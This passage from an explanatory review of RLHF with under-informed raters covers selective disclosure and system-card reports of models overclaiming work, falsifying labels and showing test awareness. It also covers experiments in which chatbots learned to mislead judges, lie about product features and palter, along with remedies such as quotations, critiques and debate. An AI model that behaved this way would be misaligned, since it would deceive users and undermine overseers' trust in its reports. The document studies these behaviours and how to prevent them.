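The ambiguity does vanish in the second example, in which an agent installs the programming language Python and can then add a maths library called NumPy. The absence of a message can mean success here, because a successful NumPy installation leaves no message by default, while a failure is always visible. Success is worth 5, failure −1, and skipping NumPy 0. The agent can also request a detailed log that proves its success, but the rater finds long logs annoying, so success is then worth only 4. The table shows what happens when success and failure are equally likely.

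| Option | True value | Rating if the rater is 90% sure silence means success | Rating if the rater is 10% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting rater teaches the agent to take credit for work it skipped, and the distrustful rater teaches it to produce logs that nobody wants. A developer who knows what the rater believes about the unseen steps can do better in both cases. The developer can find the value of Python by comparing the ratings for a visible NumPy failure with Python installed and one without it. This gives the value of installing Python and stopping there, which the developer can then separate from the average for the silent log.

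Lang and colleagues simulated two settings of each of their two examples, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs the program knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the ratings in that setting left it ambiguous which policy was best.

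Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the belief attributed to a rater cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But real raters are hard to model, because their beliefs differ and nobody has a belief about every line of a long log. The researchers suggest modelling what raters expect about the few features that matter to them.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a simpler option for cases where the rater sees only part of what the model did but understands all of that part. During training, the developer gives the reward model only what the rater saw. This keeps it from learning that hidden errors go with good ratings, which it can learn if it reads the full record. The hope is that the reward model will learn from visible failures that failures are bad, and apply this when it later reads full records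 that contain hidden failures. The theory allows for this but doesn't guarantee it.

Other proposals give the rater more information, such as more of the evidence. Liang and colleagues, who cite this theory, propose that people rate an answer after learning how things turned out.

### True answers that mislead

The theory assumes that the rater's view depends on what happened and not directly on what the AI chooses to report. Lang and colleagues set aside cases such as an AI that manages someone's savings and tells them the savings are growing when they aren't. A chatbot's answer is also a report the AI chooses to make. The definitions still apply if the record includes the answer along with everything the model read and did, but a model that writes its own report can mislead in many more ways than one that can only suppress error messages, and it can do so without writing anything false.

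A chatbot can mislead a user by presenting true but partial evidence. Suppose 80 percent of reviewers like a good television and 40 percent like a poor one, and a shopper thinks a particular set is equally likely to be either. A chatbot reads ten reviews of the set and accurately quotes three favorable ones. If it picked the three at random, the shopper should now be 89 percent sure that the set is good. If it would have quoted three favorable reviews whenever it could find them, the shopper should be only 55 percent sure, because a poor set would have at least three favorable reviews out of ten 83 percent of the time. An annotator who checked every quotation would find no errors in either case.

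A chatbot's answer can leave out a drawback. For example, it might praise a TV's contrast, price and sound without mentioning that the TV isn't 8K. The rater sees the same text whether the model found no drawback, never looked for one, or found one and left it out. Annotators can be told to penalize missing information, as they are in the *HelpSteer2* guidelines, but they can't mark something as missing unless they know or suspect it exists.

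Answers may also omit where a claim came from. "This set has low input lag" reads the same whether the model took it from an independent test, the manufacturer's advertisement or its own memory after a failed search. A well-informed reader would weigh these sources differently. A rater who sees only the sentence must judge it by an average of the possible sources, and so gives poorly sourced claims too much credit and well-sourced ones too little.

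An omission matters if the missing fact would have changed the reader's decision or an informed rater's judgement. Otherwise, leaving things out is not a fault, since every useful summary omits most of what its author read, and a shopper doesn't want all ten reviews. Raters who punish every omission would encourage overjustification, with answers full of citations, caveats and accounts of the model's own effort. PRISM participants preferred longer answers, so such answers might also be rated higher for their length, even if the additions are of no use to the reader.

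### When silence gives the seller away

Economists have studied a similar problem in markets where the seller knows more about a product than the buyer. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, showed that buyers can sometimes work out what a silent seller is hiding.

Suppose televisions are equally likely to have a picture quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each seller has an unforgeable certificate of quality and can show it for free. If nobody showed a certificate, buyers would expect the average quality, 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then expect an average of 2 from the sellers who stayed silent, so sellers with a 3 would show their certificates too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and sellers with a 2 would follow, leaving only the worst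 sellers silent. Economists call this unravelling. Sceptical buyers learn the quality of every television without asking, because any seller who can prove they are better than the silent ones gains by doing so.

The argument fails if some sellers have no certificate to show. Suppose half of them have none and don't know their own quality. Buyers then can't tell a seller who is hiding a bad result from one who has no result. Even perfectly sceptical buyers would expect a silent seller's set to have a quality of about 2.6, so sellers with a 1 or 2 would do better to keep quiet. Sellers may also have to pay to show a certificate, and a silent seller may just have decided it wasn't worth the expense.

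This explains why suspicion didn't help in the installation example. An agent that did nothing couldn't prove it, because its log looked the same as the log of an agent that hid a failure. If the log also listed every command, and the agent couldn't alter the list, the rater would see that the first agent had tried nothing and give it 0. An attempt with no reported result could only be a failure, so hiding errors would get an average rating of −1, and RLHF would select the right policy.

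Chatbots often don't meet the conditions for unravelling. Sellers must be unable to lie, but the store's chatbot did lie. The reader must also know that the model has the information. A shopper can reasonably be suspicious if a store's own chatbot doesn't mention a television's resolution, but has less reason to be if a general chatbot doesn't mention a fault it may never have read about. Finally, the reader must know what information is missing. Someone who has never heard of input lag, the delay between pressing a button and seeing the result, won't notice that a recommendation for a gaming television leaves it out.

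Even when the other conditions hold, people may not be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game. Senders chose whether to reveal private information to receivers, who then had to act on what they were told or not told. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, contrary to the unravelling argument. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their results. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average.

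The need for feedback is worrying for training on ratings because annotators usually move on to the next answer without learning what the last one left out, and many users never find out either. Unlike the senders, a policy doesn't have to predict how trusting its readers are, because training will favor omitting drawbacks as long as raters overrate the answers that do so.

The receivers knew that someone in the game might withhold information from them. A person who thinks of a chatbot as a neutral reference work may have less reason to wonder what it left out. But users who notice several omissions may become more suspicious, as the receivers did when they got feedback.

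### Omissions recorded in system cards

Developers record some of their models' omissions and false reports in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model before or around its release. Lang and colleagues cite the 2024 card for o1, in which OpenAI reported that the model sometimes knowingly gave incorrect information or left out something important. The cards from 2026 are mostly about agents, whose users often see only a final summary of a long task.

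OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of whether a model's final message after a coding task misrepresents what it did. Examples include claiming actions it never completed, checks it never ran, tools it didn't have, or background work that wasn't happening. In another test, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally need web search, disabled the search tool, and counted how often the model failed to mention this in its final message. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and failed to mention the missing search tool about ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out a standard instruction meant to prevent it, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

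OpenAI also had both models redo the final step of 54,218 tasks from its staff's coding sessions, and a monitoring system flagged misaligned behavior. Astra received low-severity flags on 13.6 percent of tasks and Sol on 19.5 percent. OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overclaimed success as typical examples of low-severity behavior, but the flags also covered other faults. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that became less common.

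This comparison has a weakness that the theory predicts. The monitor judged each model by its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the decline in flags could therefore reflect less evidence in the reasoning rather than better behavior.

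Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether Astra gave its users and developers false or selective reports. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. When a person asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated a false claim or did not correct an earlier one. Apollo doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence that Astra is well behaved, partly because Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 41 to 51 percent of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

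Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers 886 sessions of Mythos 5's use inside the company, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026). In some sessions, the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A user who read only the result could not have told a guess from a checked answer. Digital Applied (2026) reports from the same card that the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work was 4.6 percent for the new generation, compared with 65.2 percent for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6.

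Claude Mythos Preview, released earlier in 2026, also did better than its predecessors when it lacked a tool. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's card, earlier Claude models often made up commands and results, as if they had run a program or searched a database. Mythos Preview instead told the user that it didn't have the tool and offered an alternative.

These records don't show that human ratings caused the behavior. An automatic test that checks only whether code runs could also reward a model for skipping work, and some false reports may be careless mistakes. OpenAI attributes misaligned behavior in coding mostly to models being too eager to finish the task and reading the user's instructions too permissively. To find out whether ratings can teach a model to mislead people, researchers have to train models with raters who lack the facts and see what changes.

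## Experiments in which the judge lacked the facts

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on two hard tasks, then asked people to judge the models' answers from before and after training. Both tasks had answer keys, so the researchers could tell whether people approved more answers because more were correct or because wrong answers had become more convincing.

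### Reading questions and programs

In the reading task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote short Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on sample inputs and check the results.

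For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule after finding that people checked a program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

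To evaluate the results, Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read in full. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model had written an answer.

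| Task and training signal | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The rates at which judges accepted wrong answers cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model got wrong. The 58.5 percent rate of mistaken verdicts doesn't necessarily mean that judges did worse than guessing. Wen and colleagues counted "not sure" as a rejection, so doubt about a correct answer counted as a mistake.

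The evaluators seem to have tried at least as hard with the trained models. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Across the three cases, 71 to 90 percent of evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

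Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. The untrained version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made it easier to catch. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so people relied more on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the official ones. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the official tests, but its errors were easier to spot.

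Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding actual correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. These models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the flawed signals. This supports their explanation that a flawed training signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the models misleading.

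They also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3 out of 100, where 50 is chance, at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. On the model trained with the two easiest tests, their probe did little better than chance, possibly because that model had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

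### What a re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend this work but instead found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). In the reading task, both reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument during training. Without the story, they could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check whether the story supported it.

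The policy also saw little of the story, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter about 98 percent of the time, A in some runs and B in others. A policy can still learn to write better arguments for its guesses when it cannot work out the answer.

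They then repeated the reading task with a general reward model and gave both it and the policy the full story. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the policy explain its reasoning before answering. They also showed the reward model which of the policy's quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it had stayed near 50 percent, the level expected from guessing.

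Some of this gain may have come from the policy learning to finish its answers. The training record starts at 36 percent, below chance, and Chandna and colleagues mention that the policy sometimes ran out of space before answering. But guessing alone would not produce 72 percent, so the policy must also have become better at choosing.

To separate the effect of the missing text from that of the newer model, they took the story away from the reward model again and shortened the policy's copy. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They say that "reward hacking" still disappeared, because they define it as reward rising while accuracy falls, and accuracy did not fall. This is weaker evidence against the original study than it sounds, because Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may be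 doing the same, though only a new test with human evaluators could settle whether it is.

Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges often cannot check a long source. They added that human judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. The reply is partly persuasive, since three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens. But the judges in the earlier research had other help in deciding which arguments were right, and a judge's limits don't explain why the policy should be unable to read the story. Wen and colleagues had also presented their setup as standard practice, while Chandna and colleagues think most developers would treat the limits on both the judge and the policy as bugs.

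Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither limit, but an appendix lists the inputs used in training, and the story is not among them. A reader could easily miss this. The appendix doesn't mention that the policy received a shortened story.

The programming task had milder problems. The code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not re-run this task, the reading task with the other reward model, or the human study. Each run took eight specialized processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

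The re-examination does not change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It does undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the increase, at least in the reading task, where the policy could learn little except persuasion. The programming result is probably sounder, because most of the descriptions were intact and the reward imitated reasonably well how people check code. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on ratings creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much too large. Carroll, who also worked on the earlier study in which chatbots learned to target susceptible simulated users, does not dismiss the risk.

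### A store chatbot with hidden product data

The false claim about 8K televisions comes from an experiment in which the policy, a chatbot, had the facts. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues simulated a store where each shopper has one essential requirement and chooses among three products. The chatbot sees a table of eight features for each product, some of them marked "not specified". The shopper sees at most the prices and has to ask the chatbot about everything else. The researchers also built versions for restaurants and online courses.

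A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper. It talked to two stores' chatbots, decided what to buy, and said which store had given better service. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons for each kind of task. None of the training ratings came from people, so the experiment shows what a chatbot learns from a simulated rater that lacks the product data.

The researchers also had the simulated shopper rate its satisfaction from 1 to 5. They told it to reserve a 5 for clear and accurate information and a 1 for misleading or incorrect information. But the shopper could not check the product data, so it could give a 5 to a confident falsehood.

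The researchers measured the shopper's actual benefit, or utility, with a simple formula:

- If the shopper buys nothing, utility is 0.
- If the product lacks the required feature, utility is −1.
- If the product has the feature, utility is the lowest price of any product with the feature, divided by the price paid.

In one of the paper's examples, the simulated shopper needs an 8K television. Two sets have 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438. A third costs $1,010, and its resolution is not specified. Buying the $1,438 set gives a utility of 1, and buying the $1,860 set gives 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77. If the $1,010 set is not 8K, buying it gives −1. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that the $1,010 set was the cheapest 8K set, and the shopper bought it.

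The formula is crude because it treats a wrong purchase as the same loss whether the television was cheap or expensive, and it overstates the loss for a shopper who can return it for free. But the chatbot can't raise this score by making the shopper feel better about a bad purchase, so the score is a useful check on the ratings.

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The table shows average results for Llama-2-7b, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1.

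| Training | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight ratings | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight ratings | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is equivalent to about 4.9 out of 5. An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of the simulated shoppers bought a product without the feature they needed, because only those purchases score below zero. A chatbot that persuaded every shopper to buy nothing would have had a higher average utility, 0.

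### Why a simulated outcome can help

A hindsight rating is given after the rater has seen the consequences of following the answer. In the hindsight version of the training, the simulated shopper chose a product and then learned whether it met the requirement before comparing the two stores. A language model supplied the outcome, so nobody had to buy a real television.

The chatbot can influence what the shopper expects, but even an unreliable simulator's report about a given product is beyond its influence, provided that report does not depend on the conversation. Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. If the chatbot says so, the shopper buys nothing and gives a rating of 0. If it lies, the shopper buys a set, then gives 1 if the set seems to be 8K and −1 if it does not.

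The lie gets a rating of 1 if the shopper rates the chat immediately, but −1 if the shopper first sees the outcome from a perfect simulator. If the simulator instead wrongly reports an 8K picture 20 percent of the time, the lie averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so honesty still gets the better rating. In this example, lying gets the better rating only if the simulator is wrong more than half the time.

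Hindsight removes the reward for raising false hopes, but the chatbot could still learn to exploit consistent errors in the simulator, because it influences which product the shopper buys. For example, if the simulator wrongly assumed that every television from one brand had 8K, training would favor recommending that brand.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with the chatbot's own small model. With PPO, average utility was 0.12 for the weaker simulator, 0.18 for the larger one, and −0.71 for immediate ratings. At least in this store, training with a fairly inaccurate simulator worked much better than training without one.

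A rater who sees the outcome of a purchase can still lack important facts. In one of the paper's examples, a shopper wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them. The shopper bought it and found that its racks were adjustable, but would not know that the cheaper model had them too. The purchase has a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues also tried "oracle" hindsight, which shows the rater all the product information, and found that ratings and utility then moved closely together.

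Raters judging in hindsight also need to see enough of the consequences. Liang and colleagues prove that if each step's benefit counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the error from leaving out later steps shrinks exponentially with the number of steps the rater sees. For example, if each step's benefit is between 0 and 1 and counts 90 percent as much as the one before, the whole future is worth at most 10. The steps after step 10 can still be worth up to 3.1, but those after step 50 are worth less than 0.05. A shopper can learn a television's resolution in an evening, but someone who leaves a job on a chatbot's advice may need years to find out whether it was a good idea.

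### What human shoppers did

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8b on 200 people. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked one of the chatbots about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

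| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same ratings at the end of the chat. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, those ratings correlated with utility, so satisfied customers tended to have made better purchases. There was no significant correlation for the other chatbot. How informative a rating is therefore depends on the model being rated as well as on the rater.

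The study was fairly artificial. Participants did not spend their own money or take a television home, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance. The study used only ten shopping scenarios, and because the researchers assigned the requirements, they could not learn whether anyone would have wanted 8K. Participants also did not try the original, untrained model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from immediate ratings making the chatbot worse and how much from hindsight making it better.

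Liang and colleagues checked their simulated rater against people in a separate study with ten scenarios. The language model preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. The agreement is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are also compatible with a true match rate of about 70 percent.

The effects also extended to questions unrelated to shopping. Training on immediate ratings did very little damage to Llama-3-8b's average score on one set of tests for made-up information, which fell from 0.44 to 0.43. It did clear damage to the model's score on a test of recognizing false answers to questions, which fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Training on hindsight ratings instead raised the two scores to 0.50 and 0.58.

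### True statements that mislead

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took a closer look at the models trained on immediate ratings for *RLHS*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it.

The researchers varied what the chatbot knew about the cheapest product in each scenario, then recorded how often it said the product had the required feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8b.

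| What the chatbot's data said | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To test whether the model could still identify the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it separately whether each product had the feature. They took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. The accuracy of its beliefs had fallen much less than the accuracy of its claims, which suggests that training had made its claims reflect its beliefs less closely.

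They summarize this with a Bullshit Index, which is

1 − |correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims|

A score near 0 means that a model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and a score near 1 means that they are almost unrelated. A model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0, because the index measures indifference to the truth and the model's claims would still depend on its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after training. This increase may partly reflect excessive optimism, because the index can also rise when a model still follows its beliefs but needs less evidence to say "yes". The researchers also acknowledge that a model's answer probabilities are an imperfect measure of its beliefs.

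They then had a language model, o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading language in the answers. Empty rhetoric sounds appealing but has no substance, weasel words avoid a firm claim, and unverified claims lack evidence. Paltering uses true statements to create a false impression, usually by leaving something out.

In one example, a shopper wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two models have one, at $363 and $302, and the data for a $268 model does not specify the filter. Before training, the chatbot correctly recommended the $302 model. After training, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its cord and easily emptied bin, without mentioning that the filter was unknown. The word "may" kept the recommendation from being false. But the chatbot also called the model popular with customers, for which it had no evidence,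 so the paper's example of paltering does not consist only of true statements.

All four kinds became more common in the store after training. Paltering reportedly rose by 58 percent and unverified claims by 56 percent. The increases were much smaller elsewhere. On BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants discuss products and services or give expert guidance, they were about 8 and 9 percent. On political questions, both were about 4 percent. The store seems to be an especially bad case, perhaps because the models had trained there.

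Paltering was also associated with worse purchases. After adjustment for the other three kinds of language, conversations with paltering had 0.49 lower utility before training and 0.89 lower utility afterwards. The corresponding reductions for unverified claims were 0.58 and 0.53. Liang and colleagues conclude that paltering became more harmful. But a chatbot has more incentive to palter when a product lacks the required feature, which is also when a purchase can go wrong. The products, rather than the wording, may therefore explain some of the association.

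The measurement of paltering is the weakest part of the work. When 1,200 people judged a sample of BullshitEval answers, with ten people for each judgement, their agreement was only 0.11 on paltering and 0.03 on weasel words, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority on paltering 70 percent of the time, and always matched it in the easy cases, where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

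This disagreement is partly to be expected, because participants saw only the user's question and the assistant's answer and often couldn't know what the answer had left out. In a follow-up study, 300 people read the AI judge's reasoning first, and 92 percent of their individual verdicts on paltering then matched the judge's. The researchers acknowledge that seeing the judge's verdict probably influenced people, so this figure doesn't show that they would have noticed the omissions themselves.

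Prompts, as well as ratings, can cause paltering. When a prompt told GPT-4o-mini to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, its rate of paltering rose by 9.7 percentage points without further training. On the project's website, Liang and colleagues recommend hindsight ratings as a remedy. *Machine Bullshit* does not test how often hindsight-trained models palter, but the dishwasher example suggests they would still palter when the outcome doesn't reveal what the chatbot left out.

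### What the judge and the policy could see

These experiments differ in what the policy knew as well as in what the judge knew, which affects how much each can show.

| Experiment | Seen by the judge in training | Seen by the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | Question, options and argument | About a tenth of the story | Approval rose, correctness barely changed |
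| Wen and colleagues, programming | Results of two easy tests | Problem, sometimes cut short | Approval rose, correctness barely changed |
| Chandna and colleagues, reading | Full story and argument | Full story | Accuracy rose |
| Liang and colleagues, immediate ratings | Conversation, sometimes prices | All product data | Ratings rose, utility fell |
| Liang and colleagues, hindsight ratings | Conversation and outcome of the purchase | All product data | Ratings and utility rose |

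The two versions of the store experiment are the cleanest comparison because only the judge's information changed. They are good evidence that a judge who lacks the facts can teach a policy to misstate facts it has. In the corrected reading experiment, both the judge and the policy received the story, so we can't tell whose access mattered more. However, Wen and colleagues found that correctness rose when they rewarded it directly. If the policy saw the same shortened stories in that run, better judging alone produced some improvement, even though the policy still lacked most of the text.

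A false answer may harm the user equally whether the policy bluffed because it lacked the facts or contradicted data it had, but the remedies differ. A policy that bluffs can give a real answer once it has the facts. The store's chatbot already had the product data, so giving it more information would not have helped. Instead, the judge needed to know what happened after the purchase.

The human evaluators in the reading task could see the entire passage, but three minutes was too little time to use it. They accepted 65 to 70 percent of the trained models' wrong answers on questions the untrained model had also got wrong. None of these experiments trained a policy on human ratings while varying only how much the raters could see or how much time they had to check it, so the size of the effect in ordinary annotation is still unknown.

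## Ways to improve or replace the rating

The shopper rated a false answer highly because they couldn't see the product data, so the simplest fix is to show raters more of the evidence. Developers have also tried changing who judges, rewarding measured results, and adding the user's welfare to the criteria judges use.

### Quoted sources

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind language model that backed each answer with a short quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. The software allowed only quotations that appeared word for word in the page, so the model could not invent one. Raters found 80 percent of its answers to a set of factual questions both plausible and supported. When the model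 declined the third of questions it was least sure about, the figure rose to 90 percent.

An answer supported by a quote can still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59 percent of one version's answers plausible and supported, but only 22 percent truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the format encourages such answers, because a truthful answer would have had nothing to quote; hardly any web page states that Red Bull does not make wings grow.

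They also warn about cherry-picking. A quoted study may convince a reader who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it. Finding the quoted passage in its source wouldn't reveal the omission. To check for omissions, the reader would have to read everything the model read, which is the work the quotation was supposed to save.

Readers who open every citation in an answer can still miss relevant evidence that the model was given but didn't cite. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts marked which of the passages retrieved for each medical question were relevant, about 3.5 on average. GPT-4o cited 49 percent of the relevant passages and Llama-3.1-8B cited 27 percent. The retrieved passages together covered 41 percent of the statements that a good answer had to contain, but the ones GPT-4o cited covered only 31 percent.

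Sources can support a claim even when the answer doesn't quote the relevant evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) reports that the quotations Claude Opus 5 attached fully supported 37 percent of its clinical claims. When an AI judge searched the sections the model had read, the share of supported claims rose to 85 percent. A rater who marked down every poorly quoted claim would have penalized many that the sources supported.

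Developers can't assume that an AI judge will look for omissions either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the instructions for a judge that checked AI-written clinical notes against transcripts of the visits. The judge's developers had instructed it not to flag anything that was in the transcript but missing from the note.

### What to show a rater

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger tests of which aids help raters. Google DeepMind researchers asked online workers whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for individual workers.

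People were more accurate than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences (of 1,918) where it was least confident. The fact-checker was right about 60 percent of the time on these, while a majority vote of workers was right 71 percent. Sending just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

On the same difficult sentences, individual workers who saw the fact-checker's search results and quotations were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those without help. Most of this gain disappeared when workers also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict, because they then followed the verdict when it was wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found it hard to help judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

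Combining the fact-checker with a vote of workers who saw the quotations raised accuracy to 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of this gain. The unassisted votes came from the first round of the study, and workers later improved without any help, from 75 to 83 percent on the full set. By then the quotations no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the fact-checker's full output made people less accurate.

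For a developer, the lesson is probably to show evidence without the verdict, and to keep testing whether the evidence still helps. But the workers judged one sentence at a time, so an answer made entirely of accurate sentences would have passed no matter what it left out.

### AI-written critiques

A critique directs the rater to a possible fault. OpenAI used RLHF to train a model, CriticGPT, to critique ChatGPT's code. Critiques are hard to rate without knowing what is wrong with the code, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, had contractors insert subtle bugs and describe them. When the contractors then compared critiques, they knew at least one fault that a good critique should mention.

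CriticGPT caught more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. It also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

This narrows the information gap when the error is visible in the answer, as it usually is in code. CriticGPT read only the question and the answer. A critic that read only the store chatbot's reply would have no more information about the televisions than the shopper did, so it would need the product table to be useful. Developers could perhaps adapt the method of inserting bugs to omissions by deleting a known drawback from an answer and rewarding critics that point out that it is missing.

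### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. Menick and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy for cherry-picked quotations, because the opposing model gains by quoting what the first model left out.

Early results on debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates in 2022 did not help judges, and that debates in 2023 and 2024 helped mainly when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. That study and *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested human judges who started with mistaken beliefs or strong opinions. Both compared debate with a single AI adviser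 that argued for the wrong answer about half the time. The adviser stands in for ordinary RLHF, in which the rater hears only one side.

| Study | What judges heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
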